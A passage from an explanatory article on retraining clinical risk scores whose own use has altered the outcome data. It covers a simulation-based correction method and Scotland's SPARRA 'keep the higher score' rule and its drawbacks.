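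Overlap can also fail. Boeken and colleagues test the method on a simulation in which people act whenever the forecast exceeds 50%. After the launch, everyone with a forecast that high gets the action, so the data cannot show their risk without it. The estimate therefore depends on extending a curve fitted to the lower risks. The simulation shows how the method corrects a retrained forecaster, but not that hospitals or other services could meet the conditions.

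Intentions may also differ from what people would do. A doctor who knows a forecast is coming may think less carefully about the first answer, and one who has already written down "no treatment" may be slower to change that decision after a warning. Operators could limit the second problem by asking about only a small random sample of cases. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that getting these measurements can be difficult, and recommend further work on how wrong the estimates could be when the assumptions fail.

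### Keeping the higher of two scores

SPARRA, Scotland's score for the risk of emergency admission, had this problem on a national scale. Doctors had been using version 3 since 2012–13, so its effects were already present in the 2013 to 2018 records that researchers used to train version 4.

Ideally, according to Liley and colleagues, doctors would act on the version 3 score before looking at version 4 and acting on that. Version 4 would then predict risk under the same conditions as in its training data. They considered this impractical and proposed giving doctors the higher of the two scores. They wanted to avoid underestimating anyone's risk, since they could not measure the untouched risk.

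They report that the rule slightly worsens calibration and the ranking of patients, but they measured this on outcomes that version 3 had already influenced. Even a score that perfectly matched the risk patients would have had without that influence would appear to overestimate risk on these outcomes, so this test can't be used to tell how much of the apparent loss is real.

In the hypothetical service, the old score for the riskiest tenth is 10% and the retrained one is 8%, so the rule keeps 10%. This is correct in world A, where naive updating would have been wrong, but six points too low in world B. The rule prevents underestimation only if the old score was accurate and the untouched risk has not risen since, or if that risk has risen so much that the event rate among shown cases is close to the untouched risk.

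Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, who include some of the researchers behind SPARRA version 4, call the rule the best option available at the time but not a general solution. They first object that overestimating risk also does harm, by causing unnecessary treatment or diverting care from people who need it more. If a new treatment cut the untouched risk in the riskiest tenth from 10% to 5%, the retrained score would be about 4%, but under the rule the service would still report 10%.

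The rule also has no obvious extension to later updates. Taking the highest of all past scores increases the overestimation with each update. For example, if each group's untouched risk varies independently from one version to the next around an average of 10%, with a standard deviation of one point, the higher of two accurate scores averages 10.6% and the highest of five averages 11.2%. Dropping the oldest score does not solve the problem, because that score influenced the outcomes on which the next version was trained.

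Finally, the rule makes the service more vulnerable to drift, because the service keeps using a score that reflects the population of several years ago.
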